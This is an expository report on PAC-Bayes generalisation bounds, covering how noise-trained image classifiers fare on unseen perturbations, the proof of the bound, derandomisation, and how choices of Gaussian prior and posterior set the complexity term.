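# PAC-Bayes bounds and generalisation to perturbations not seen in training

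## What is to be explained, and what is the argument?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error that a trained model will make on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. These bounds go back to theorems that David McAllester published in 1998 and 1999. They add a complexity term to the model's training error, and this term grows as training moves the model further from a starting distribution that the analyst fixes in advance. Theorists use them mainly to explain why large neural networks, which can memorise their training data, still do well on new examples.

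Some authors use the same bounds more ambitiously, to argue that a model that grows little during training will also cope with input disturbances that never occurred in training. How plausible this sounds depends a good deal on the disturbance.

### A classifier trained on noise

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel of a picture. The numbers are drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network with this noise on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, trained and tested on clean pictures, gets about 95% of test pictures right. At σ = 0.15, the network trained with noise correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of test pictures with the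 same noise. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy fell to 62.2%, while training accuracy stayed above 99%.

The noise process was the same in training and test here, so the network's drop of more than twenty points came from the new photographs alone. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) studied the same situation with noise and with blur in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They found that corrupting a tenth of the training pictures was enough to cut the loss sharply on a fully corrupted test set. But they matched the type and strength of the corruption in training and test, so their result applies only to new pictures with the kind of corruption used in training.

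Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a network on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, adding noise of σ = 0.5 to half of each batch. They then increased the noise on each test picture until the network erred. The median amount needed was 39.0 for the network without this fine-tuning and 74.8 with it. On the same scale, noise at the training strength measures about 135. The fine-tuned network therefore erred on half of the test pictures at noise well below the training strength, so the gain is no evidence that it resists anything stronger.

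*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It varied the training and test noise strengths separately on handwritten digits, using noise that replaces pixels instead of adding to them. For a given test strength, the best training strength was close to it. Training on noise stronger than the test noise did much less harm than training on weaker noise. Networks trained with a corruption probability of 0.75, which leaves digits that a person can hardly read, still classified 80–90% of clean digits correctly.

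Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it removes fine detail, whereas noise adds it. Ford and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of varying strength up to σ = 0.1 with one trained without noise. The noise-trained network was more accurate on glass blur (79.6% against 51.1%) but less accurate on motion blur (71.6% against 81.2%). The loss was larger on the most severe reduction in contrast, where the noise-trained network scored 19.4% and the other 85.7%. Guessing gives 10%. The ImageNet network of Rusak and colleagues did better. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 43% on motion blur and fell slightly on fog, from 46% to 44%.

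The last case is an attack, which is a search for the small change to a particular picture that does the most harm to a particular network. Rusak and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The untreated network kept 18.1% accuracy and the noise-trained one kept 28.1%, so noise training helped, but much less than training on attacks, which gave 58.5%.

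One can therefore demand three things of a model trained on perturbed data:

- that it handle new examples under the same perturbation process;
- that it handle the same perturbation at greater strength;
- that it handle a perturbation of another type.

A perturbation counts as unseen only if it is stronger than those used in training or of a different type. A method can generalise to new examples but fail on both kinds of unseen perturbation, and the word "robust" in a paper's title seldom makes clear which of these three cases the paper tests.

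### The working vocabulary

The risk of a model is its expected error over the distribution that produces the data, and its empirical risk is its average error on the training sample. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. For the CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, the empirical risk is 0.1% and the risk, which one can only estimate from test images, is about 22.5%.

Standard bounds assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. Two hundred noisy versions of one photograph are not independent examples, even if the noise is fresh each time, because they all come from the same photograph. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* that robots break the assumption in another way,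 because each motion constrains what the robot can observe next.

A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. Ford and colleagues write p for the distribution of clean images and q for a distribution of corrupted ones. When a network is trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the distribution shifts from p to q. If the network is trained on the corrupted images instead, q becomes the training distribution and the shift disappears. Explaining how a network generalises to new examples from its training distribution therefore requires no theory of shift, even if those images are heavily corrupted.

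PAC-Bayes theory compares distributions over a model's weights. The prior is fixed without using the data on which the bound is computed, and the posterior is chosen after seeing those data. Despite the names, neither has to express a belief or come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in nats, how far the posterior is from the prior. For a single weight, if both distributions are bell curves of width σ with centres a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). It is half a nat when the centres are one width apart and four and a half nats when they are three widths apart.

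Two measures of the size of a weight matrix recur in this report. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so it depends only on the direction the matrix stretches most. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and it takes every direction into account. For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 4 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5.

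Sharpness is how much the loss rises when someone perturbs the weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value of a single weight w and h is the curvature. Random weight noise of standard deviation σ then raises the average loss by ½hσ². With σ = 0.1, the average loss rises by 0.5 at a sharp minimum with h = 100 and by 0.005 at a flat one with h = 1. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses the many-weight version of this formula, which adds up the curvatures in all directions, to bring sharpness into a PAC-Bayes bound.

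### Perturbed inputs and perturbed weights

Sharpness concerns the weights, but the example above perturbed the classifier's inputs. The argument about unseen perturbations switches between weights and inputs, often within a paragraph, so it helps to compare them in the simplest possible model.

Suppose a model's output is wx, the product of one weight and one input. Changing the weight by u changes the output by ux, and changing the input by δ changes it by wδ. With w = 100 and x = 0.01, changing the weight by 1 moves the output by only 0.01, but changing the input by 0.1 moves it by 10. So a model can be very stable to weight perturbations and still be very sensitive to input perturbations. Real networks have many layers, and perturbing the weights in one layer also perturbs the input to the next. The two kinds of stability can therefore be related, but the relation needs its own argument.

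Weight perturbations enter PAC-Bayes theory because a common choice of posterior is a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The bound then applies to the average error of models drawn from that distribution. The distribution is usually just a mathematical device, but *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to represent physical noise, since analog computer chips store weights imprecisely. On CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), a network trained without noise fell from 79.3% accuracy to 47.1% under weight noise of strength 0.07. Under the same test noise, accuracy was 50.1% after training with noise of 0.02, 59.4% after training with 0.07, and 61.4% after training with 0.08.

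Their theorem is asymmetric in the same way. It bounds the error under weight noise by the training error under *stronger* weight noise plus a term that grows with the weight norm. It gives no bound when the test noise is stronger than the training noise. The noise is in the weights rather than the inputs, so a result like theirs can support a claim about input perturbations, such as blurred or noisy photographs, only with a further step.

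### The argument in steps

No single paper is the standard source for the argument, and its versions differ in what they constrain and what they guarantee. The full argument is as follows.

1. The model has low training error under perturbation.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound limits its error on new data to that training error plus a complexity term.
3. The complexity term rises with model growth.
4. Restraint during training keeps the growth small, and with it the complexity term.
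5. So the model's good performance carries over to unseen perturbations.

Restraint in step 4 can mean weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a cap on the distance from the starting weights, or a limit on the number of weights that training may change.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) give a recent version in *The Geometry of Robustness*. They fine-tune CLIP, a large pretrained model that links images with text. They define separate risks for ordinary images, images from shifted distributions and attacked images, and aim to limit the worst of the three. Their bound starts from the training error on ordinary images, so it does not even require the perturbed training error of step 1. It then adds the squared distance from the pretrained weights, a sharpness term, and a measure of how far apart the three distributions are.

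### What can grow

"Growth" here has nothing to do with adding parameters, whose number usually stays fixed during training. Authors use three different quantities.

Weight norm is the overall size of the weights. In Jacobson and colleagues' bound, the complexity term depends on the squared weight norm divided by the variance of the training noise.

Chopra and colleagues use distance from the starting weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses this distance, keeping fine-tuning inside a ball of fixed radius around a reference network. That paper's bound depends on the distance from the reference network but not on how well that network performs, so one can start from a bad model, provided that a good one lies nearby.

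Description length is the number of bits needed to store a model after compression. A network with billions of parameters can have a short description if most of its weights, or most of the changes that fine-tuning made to them, follow a simple pattern. *FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on making large language and vision models robust, cites compression analyses in which the effective complexity of language models is far below their parameter count.

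The norm of the weights, their distance from initialisation and their description length can vary independently. A pretrained weight that goes from 10 to 10.1 has a large norm but has moved very little. A million weights all equal to 10 have a huge norm but can be described in one line, while a million small random weights stored to many digits have a small norm and a long description. When training starts near zero, norm and distance are nearly equal, which may be why people treat them as interchangeable. A result about one of these quantities does not transfer to the others without further work, so an author who recommends "restraint" should specify which quantity is restrained.

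### Where the weight falls

In steps 1 to 4, restraint can raise the training error that step 1 needs to be low, and a bound can be true but too loose to be informative. But step 5 needs the most scrutiny, because the meaning of "new data" changes there. In step 2 it has its usual strict meaning of unseen test data from the underlying data distribution, as in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), while in step 5 the data come from a different distribution.

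Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem. A learner has to find a hidden rectangle by testing points on a grid inside a fixed square. Making the grid finer shrinks the error inside the square towards zero, but it cannot reveal any part of the rectangle that lies outside.

A defender of step 5 could reasonably reply that perturbed photographs are not quite an unexplored region in that sense, because they resemble the originals. If a network's layers have small spectral norms, a small change in the input cannot produce a large change in the output. Restraint might then protect the model in a way that does not involve the complexity term. That would be a different argument with different conditions, and it would apply to only some meanings of growth.

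The measurements of Chopra and colleagues partly support each side. WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that stays close to the pretrained weights, moved them by 8% of their original norm and kept 60.4% accuracy on zero-shot tests, which use tasks outside the fine-tuning data. TeCoA, which trains on attacks, moved them by 47% and kept 38.8%. Under attack, however, WiSE-FT's accuracy was 0%. This rules out the shorter version of the argument, in which staying close to the starting weights is enough. It does not refute the full argument, because WiSE-FT never trained on attacks, which is step 1.

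## What does a PAC-Bayes bound guarantee?

Step 2 of the argument, from training error to error on new data, relies on a theorem. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) traces the theorem to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's "A PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator" (1997) and to two papers by McAllester. The first, from 1998, dealt with finite or countable collections of models. The second, from 1999, extended the result to continuous collections, such as neural networks with real-valued weights.

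### From one model to a distribution over models

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing the data, then tests it on n i.i.d. examples. It errs on each example independently and with the same probability, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed error rate (the empirical risk) is likely to fall below the true one (the risk). With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most the empirical risk plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about half a percentage point.

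This calculation doesn't hold for a trained classifier, because the data determine which classifier gets evaluated, and training favours classifiers that happen to make few errors on the sample. If the choice is among M classifiers, we can add up the probabilities that the bound fails for each one, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). In a case Alquier works through, with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, if the best classifier gets 26% of the sample wrong, its risk is below 32.2% with 95% probability.

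Bounds that depend on the number of models, M, don't work for neural networks. Even if every weight can only be +1 or −1, a network with a million weights has ln M of about 693,000, and with 10,000 examples the bound exceeds 1. With real-valued weights, M is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with the KL divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far training has moved the distribution.

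Write P for the prior, Q for the posterior, R(Q) for the average risk of models drawn from Q, and r(Q) for their average empirical risk. The usual modern statement, as in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), assumes a loss between 0 and 1, n i.i.d. examples, and a prior chosen independently of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

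R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The inequality holds for all posteriors at once, which makes it useful for trained networks. Any training procedure may choose Q, even one that searches for the Q with the smallest bound, without changing the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, the bound may fail for up to one sample in twenty, and nobody can tell from a sample alone whether the bound fails for it. An analyst can compute or estimate the right-hand side without a separate test set.

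### The proof

The proof measures the discrepancy between a model's empirical risk r(h) and its risk R(h) with the binary KL divergence,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coin flips that land heads with probabilities q and p, and it is zero when q = p. Let F(h) = n · kl(r(h)‖R(h)). The steps below follow Alquier's general approach but use a sharper estimate in the middle.

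The change of measure comes first. By a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, every Q satisfies

(average of F under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^F under P).

A small case shows why the inequality is plausible. Suppose P gives equal weight to M models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, so that the KL divergence is ln M. The inequality then reduces to the fact that one term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. The inequality is useful because Q depends on the data and P does not, so we only have to bound an average under P. It holds for every sample and does not yet involve any probability over samples.

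The next step bounds the exponential moment, which is the average of e^F. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013; cited elsewhere as 2004) proves that for any single model and n ≥ 8, the average of e^F over all possible samples is at most 2√n. This step uses the i.i.d. assumption, treating the model's n losses as independent quantities with a common mean, which is the risk in the theorem. For photographs with noise of strength 0.15, the theorem therefore bounds the error at that strength only.

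Relaxing the assumption that examples are identically distributed doesn't change this. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, lets each example come from its own distribution but defines the risk as the expected error averaged over those same distributions. Independence is harder to relax. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, need a different inequality at this point because an agent's successive observations depend on one another.

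Maurer's estimate holds for each model separately, so it also holds on average over models drawn from P. Swapping the order of the two averages then shows that the average of e^F under P has a mean, over samples, of at most 2√n. The swap requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. Otherwise, an analyst could set P equal to Q after training and make the KL divergence zero. With 50,000 examples, a network that had memorised random labels would then have a complexity term of about 0.01, although it would do no better than guessing on new data.

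Markov's inequality completes the argument. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ the average of e^F under P is at most 2√n/δ, and the change of measure turns this into a limit on the average of F under every Q. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages r(Q) and R(Q) is no larger than the average divergence. Dividing by n gives

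kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², then yields the square-root form.

Maurer regards Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He also shows that the exponential moment is at least √n for ordinary right-or-wrong errors, so removing the logarithm of n would take a quite different proof. Removing it would barely change the bound for large networks. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms added to the KL divergence total 38 nats in McAllester's 1999 bound and 9 in the modern version. If the KL divergence is 5,000, both give a complexity term of 0.224.

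### A worked example, and which form to use

The table shows the bound the theorem gives for three values of the KL divergence, with 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05, and a posterior whose networks average 2% training error.

| KL divergence (nats) | Complexity term, square-root form | Bound on the risk, square-root form | Bound on the risk, kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
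| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The bound depends mainly on the KL divergence per example, which is 0.01, 0.1 and 1 nat in the three rows. The bounds are upper limits, so the actual risk could be 3% in every row.

The last column uses the inequality before Pinsker's step, which is often named after Seeger and Maurer. Seeger and Langford proved its first version, and Maurer improved it. The inequality bounds the risk only implicitly. With a KL divergence of 5,000, the right-hand side is 5,009/50,000, or about 0.100, and the bound is the largest p for which kl(0.02‖p) does not exceed that value. Solving numerically gives p = 0.151.

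The kl form is tighter because a measured error rate fluctuates less when the true rate is near zero than when it is near 50%. The square-root form loses this advantage because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, which treats every error rate as if it were near 50%, where the two forms almost agree. The difference is greatest when the training error is zero. With a KL divergence of 500, the kl form then limits the risk to 1.0% and the square-root form to 7.1%. If the KL divergence stays fixed as n grows, the first limit shrinks roughly like 1/n and the second like 1/√n. Alquier stresses this point for deep networks, which often classify their training data perfectly.

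A relaxation due to Tolstikhin and Seldin gives an explicit formula. If b is the right-hand side of the kl form, the risk is at most r(Q) + √(2b·r(Q)) + 2b. In the example, this gives 0.06 for a KL divergence of 500, which is tighter than the square-root form, but 0.28 for 5,000, which is looser. Solving the kl form numerically for p avoids this looseness.

Catoni's form has an additional parameter a > 0, which one must fix before seeing the data:

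R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−a·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−a)).

In the middle row of the table, a = 2 gives 0.15, the same as the kl form to two decimals, while a = 1 and a = 5 both give 0.18. At the ideal value of a, the bound equals the kl form without its ln(2√n) term, which improves the bound negligibly here. But the ideal value depends on the data, so an analyst choosing among several values has to list them in advance and add the logarithm of their number to the KL divergence.

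Catoni's form has an advantage in training because, for a fixed a, the posterior with the smallest bound has a known exact formula. This posterior minimises r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(an) and is called the Gibbs posterior. It multiplies the prior weight of each model h by e^(−an·r(h)) and rescales the weights to sum to one. A larger a favours models with low training error more strongly and moves the posterior further from the prior.

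The square-root form is convenient for seeing what a bound depends on, Catoni's form is convenient for deriving a training objective, and the kl form is convenient for computing the final number. Work that Alquier reviews suggests that replacing kl with another measure of discrepancy would gain, on average, no more than the ln(2√n) term. A better formula can lower the bound in the example from 0.24 to 0.15, but going much lower requires a smaller KL divergence or a lower training error. Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, since the more elaborate ones have looser constants and help only with very large samples.

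### From a random network to a fixed one

R(Q) is the risk of a Gibbs predictor, which draws fresh weights from Q for each new input. People rarely deploy networks this way. If Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, it gives probability zero to every individual network, including the trained one, so the theorem does not guarantee how the trained network itself will perform. The two predictors' risks can differ greatly, as Jacobson and colleagues' experiment with weight noise showed. Theorists have several ways of moving from the Gibbs predictor to a fixed one, a step they call derandomisation.

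A PAC-Bayes bound can apply to weights that are drawn once and kept. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) contains such a bound, following Rivasplata and colleagues (2020). It replaces the KL divergence with the log ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn weights. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over draws from the posterior. For Gaussians of equal width, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL). With a KL divergence of 5,000, that is 100 nats, and a draw one standard deviation above the average raises the complexity term only from 0.224 to 0.226.

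So using a single draw loosens the bound very little numerically, but it weakens the guarantee in other ways. The probability 1 − δ now covers the draw of the weights as well as the sample, and the rule for choosing Q must be fixed beforehand. The network kept is also a randomly perturbed version of the trained one, so its training error may be higher.

If the prior covers only countably many models, Q can put all its weight on a single network h. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows, and the bound applies to h directly. If the prior gives probability 2^(−k) to a network whose description takes k bits, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a description of about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, which is tiny for a modern network. This method fails with a Gaussian prior, because P(h) is zero and the KL divergence is infinite.

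Another option is to let all the networks vote, weighted by Q. The vote can only be wrong on an input if networks holding at least half the total weight are wrong on it. By Markov's inequality, the proportion of such inputs is at most twice the average error, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R(Q). In the example, 0.15 becomes 0.30. The factor of two is loose when the networks err on different inputs, because the vote then corrects many of the mistakes. The C-bound of Lacasse and colleagues (2007) accounts for this by using the variance of the Gibbs predictor's error as well as its mean. For a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error, averaging the predictions avoids the factor of two, because the loss of an average is never more than the average loss. Voting and averaging both require running many networks instead of one.

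To get a guarantee for the trained network alone, most authors have used margins. A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) restrict Q to weight perturbations that change every score by less than γ/4 on every input, so every margin changes by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies an input, every perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on it, so the trained network's error is at most the average rate of such margins under Q. Similarly, if the trained network has a margin above γ on a training example, every perturbed network has a margin above γ/2 on it.

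However, every training example with a margin of γ or less counts as an error, even if the network classifies it correctly. A smaller γ reduces the number of these errors but permits only smaller weight perturbations, so the posterior has to be narrower and its KL divergence from the prior rises.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) uses the Jensen gap instead of margins. This gap is the loss of the network at the posterior mean minus the average loss of networks drawn from Q. By definition, the mean network's risk is R(Q) plus the expected Jensen gap on new data, and its training error is r(Q) plus the average Jensen gap on the sample. Substituting both into the PAC-Bayes bound introduces no slack and leaves one extra term, the expected gap on new data minus the average gap on the sample.

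The extra term is small if the loss and the network's outputs respond smoothly to the weights. The Jensen gap is then small on every input, so its average cannot differ much between the sample and new data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive limits on the extra term that shrink to zero as the sample grows. These limits include measures of flatness, based on the slope and curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. An earlier margin-based method by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) leaves a remainder that does not shrink.

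Their result for linear classifiers has explicit constants, so we can calculate how much derandomisation adds to the bound. This example again uses n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, with inputs of length at most 1, a single output, a weight norm of 10, and a loss between 0 and 1 whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1. The prior is centred at zero and has the same width σ as the posterior. With σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the PAC-Bayes term is 0.22, to which derandomisation adds only 0.01. With σ = 1, the KL divergence is 50 and the PAC-Bayes term falls to 0.03, but derandomisation adds 0.18. Of the three widths tried, σ = 0.5 gives the smallest total, about 0.12, of which 0.08 comes from derandomisation.

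A wide posterior thus loosens the bound only a little for the Gibbs predictor but a lot for the fixed network. The method also requires a smooth loss, which rules out the plain error rate, because that jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction changes. Bounding the error rate therefore requires a smooth loss that is never smaller than it, and the gap between the two makes the bound looser. The advantage is that training can minimise the loss in the bound by gradient descent, which is impossible with the margin loss.

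## How do the prior and the posterior set the complexity term?

The logarithm in the PAC-Bayes bound adds only a few nats, so the complexity term of a large network depends almost entirely on the prior and posterior the analyst chooses. Most analysts choose Gaussians for both because the KL divergence then has an explicit formula.

### The formula for two Gaussians

Take a network with d weights. Let the prior P be a Gaussian centred on the weights w₀ with standard deviation σ_P in every direction, and let the posterior Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w with standard deviation σ_Q in every direction. Gaussians that are equally wide in all directions are called isotropic. Writing r for the ratio of the variances, σ_Q²/σ_P², we have

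KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ_P²) + (d/2)(r − 1 − ln r).

The distance term, ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ_P²), depends on how far the trained weights are from the prior's centre. For a distance of 20, the term is 20,000 nats if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, and 5,000 nats if it is 0.2. The number of weights does not appear in this term, so moving one weight by 20 gives the same value as moving a million weights by 0.02 each.

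The width term, (d/2)(r − 1 − ln r), is zero when the two distributions are equally wide and positive otherwise. If the posterior's standard deviation is half the prior's, then r is 1/4 and the term is 0.318 nats per weight. For a million weights, the total is about 318,000 nats, or more than six nats for each of 50,000 training examples, and the bound is vacuous. With the same number of weights, a posterior 10% narrower than the prior gives about 10,400 nats, one 1% narrower gives about 100, and one twice as wide gives about 807,000. The two widths therefore have to match closely in a large network, and many analysts set them equal.

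### Wide posteriors need flat losses

If both distributions have the same standard deviation σ, only the distance term remains, and doubling σ divides it by four. But a wider posterior raises the average training loss, by ½Tσ² in the quadratic approximation used above for sharpness, where T is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

Suppose the weights have moved a distance of 20, there are 50,000 examples, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With T = 10, the best σ is about 0.165. Weight noise then adds 0.14 to the training loss and the complexity term is 0.27, so the bound exceeds the original training loss by 0.41. If the loss is ten times flatter (T = 1), the best σ is about 0.35 and the two contributions fall to 0.06 and 0.13, which roughly halves the total for the same distance.

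Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, made this trade-off numerically. They trained a network with 471,000 parameters to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of updating weights on small batches of data. Then they adjusted the posterior's centre, and a separate width for every weight, to minimise the bound. The training error rose from 0.1% to 2.8% as the posterior widened. The KL divergence ended at 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight.

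They repeated the procedure with random labels, which the network could only memorise. This time the training error rose from 0.7% to 11.2%, and the KL divergence was still 201,131 nats, about forty times as large as with the true labels. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters, so the difference came from how far the weights had to move and how much noise they could tolerate.

Langford and Caruana's older method set each width separately, by perturbing one weight until the training error rose by about one percentage point. A single weight in a large network often has almost no effect on the error, so Dziugaite and Roy could not use this method and instead optimised all the widths together by gradient descent.

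### Choosing the prior's variance

For a given posterior, the prior variance that minimises the KL divergence is σ_Q² plus the squared distance divided by d. An analyst can't insert this value into the bound, because the distance depends on the trained weights and hence on the data. The failure probability δ covers only one prior fixed in advance, so, as with the parameter a in Catoni's form, the analyst has to list the candidates beforehand and accept a looser bound in exchange for choosing among them.

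The usual method is a union bound, which divides the failure probability δ among the candidates. Dziugaite and Roy used the candidates 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., so neighbouring variances differ by about 1%. They gave the j-th candidate a share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares sum to one over the infinite list. A standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to a j of about 370, for which the union bound adds about 12 nats to the KL divergence, a negligible amount compared with 5,144 nats.

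Tuning the prior's centre in this way is impractical, because even two candidate values for each of a million weights would add 693,000 nats to the complexity term, as in the count of networks with binary weights. Choosing a separate prior variance for each weight has the same problem. The analyst can therefore tune one overall width while barely increasing the bound, but has to find a good centre without using the data in the bound.

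### Where to centre the prior

The simplest centre for the prior is zero, which makes the distance equal to the norm of all the weights taken together. But networks start training from random weights, whose norm is already considerable. In Dziugaite and Roy's network, it was about 24, given the number of weights and the distribution from which they were drawn. If the prior is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, those initial weights alone add about 117,000 nats to the complexity term.

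Dziugaite and Roy therefore centred the prior on the random initial weights, which is allowed because those weights do not depend on the data. This gave much better bounds than centring it at zero, which they attributed to symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes. A prior centred at zero treats all such arrangements alike, whereas the random start favours one of them, and training probably does not undo this.

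Symmetry can explain only part of this reduction in the KL divergence, however. The paper's lemma implies that averaging the posterior over a finite set of symmetries lowers the divergence by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, which is about 3,240 nats for all the orderings of 600 hidden units. Centring the prior on the initial weights also lowers the divergence, because it removes the contribution of random initial values that training barely changed.

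For fine-tuning, the natural centre for the prior is the pretrained network. WiSE-FT moved CLIP's weights by only 8% of their norm, so centring the prior on the pretrained weights instead of zero makes the distance term roughly 150 times smaller at a fixed prior variance. For TeCoA, which moved the weights by 47%, the term becomes only about five times smaller. The theorem still requires the prior to be independent of the examples in the bound. This condition is violated if the pretraining data contain some of the fine-tuning examples, which may be hard to rule out for data gathered from the web.

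The prior's centre determines which kind of restraint lowers the complexity term. Suppose weight decay pulls a pretrained weight from 10 to 9. Its squared distance from zero falls from 100 to 81, but its squared distance from the pretrained value rises from 0 to 1. So weight decay reduces the distance term under a zero-centred prior and can increase it under one centred on the pretrained weights.

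### Priors learned from part of the data

An analyst can also learn the prior's centre from some of the training data and compute the bound on the rest. This keeps the prior independent of the examples used to compute the bound, and the analyst can still train the final network on all the training data.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied this method in detail in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*. They ran SGD on a fraction α of the data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained the final network on all the data, starting from the same initial weights and using the same examples first. They measured the empirical risk on the remaining fraction, 1 − α, and divided the KL divergence by the number of examples in it.

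Using part of the data to choose the prior reduces the distance between the prior and the posterior, but leaves fewer examples for the bound. If the prior uses half the data, the squared distance must fall by more than half for the KL divergence per example to decrease, assuming that the widths are equal and fixed. If the prior uses nine tenths of the data, the squared distance must fall by more than 90%.

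For a given training method, the *oracle prior* is the average of the posteriors that the method would produce over all possible training samples. No analyst can compute it exactly, but for bounds that are linear in the KL divergence, it is the best prior, on average, that does not depend on the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a learned prior, which does depend on the sample, can give a tighter bound.

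The paper's example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Most of the input dimensions contain only noise, and the training step shrinks as 1/t, so the first examples influence the weights most. The first 24 contribute 98% of the variance that noisy inputs add to the weights. The oracle prior has to cover every way that noise could have turned out, and its expected bound is at least about 1.1, which is vacuous. A prior that uses the first 24 examples already contains most of the noise that occurred, which lowers the expected bound to about 0.15. The paper acknowledges that the example depends on the shrinking steps. If every example had the same influence, using the first 24 for the prior would help much less.

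Experiments on real networks support this. For networks trained by ordinary SGD on MNIST, with a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, the best bound was about 11%, while the best previously published bound was 46%. The bound became looser the longer SGD ran to reduce the training error, apparently because later steps moved the weights in directions that the prior could not predict.

In another set of experiments, Dziugaite and colleagues trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. For a network with 838,000 parameters on MNIST, a prior centred on the initial weights gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. When they learned the prior's centre from 70% of the data, the test error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, the best posterior had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while the same architecture trained normally had an error of about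 16%.

They also calculated how much the bounds would improve with an ideal prior variance for each weight. These variances depend on the posterior, so the resulting figures are not valid bounds, but they show how much could be gained. The gain was substantial when the prior was centred on the initial weights but almost nil at the values of α that gave the best bounds, so the shape of the prior hardly matters once its centre is good.

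One objection to learning the prior's centre from data is that it moves the explanation into the prior. A centre learned from 42,000 digits is already a trained classifier, and the bound doesn't explain why it works. The published MNIST figures allow a rough check. If the error on the digits in the bound was close to the test error, a bound of 30.3% from 60,000 digits corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4,200 nats, and a bound of 3.1% from the remaining 18,000 digits corresponds to about 15. Nearly all the learning happened while the prior was being learned, so the KL divergence doesn't measure it. When the posterior equals the prior, the bound is little more than an ordinary test on held-out data.

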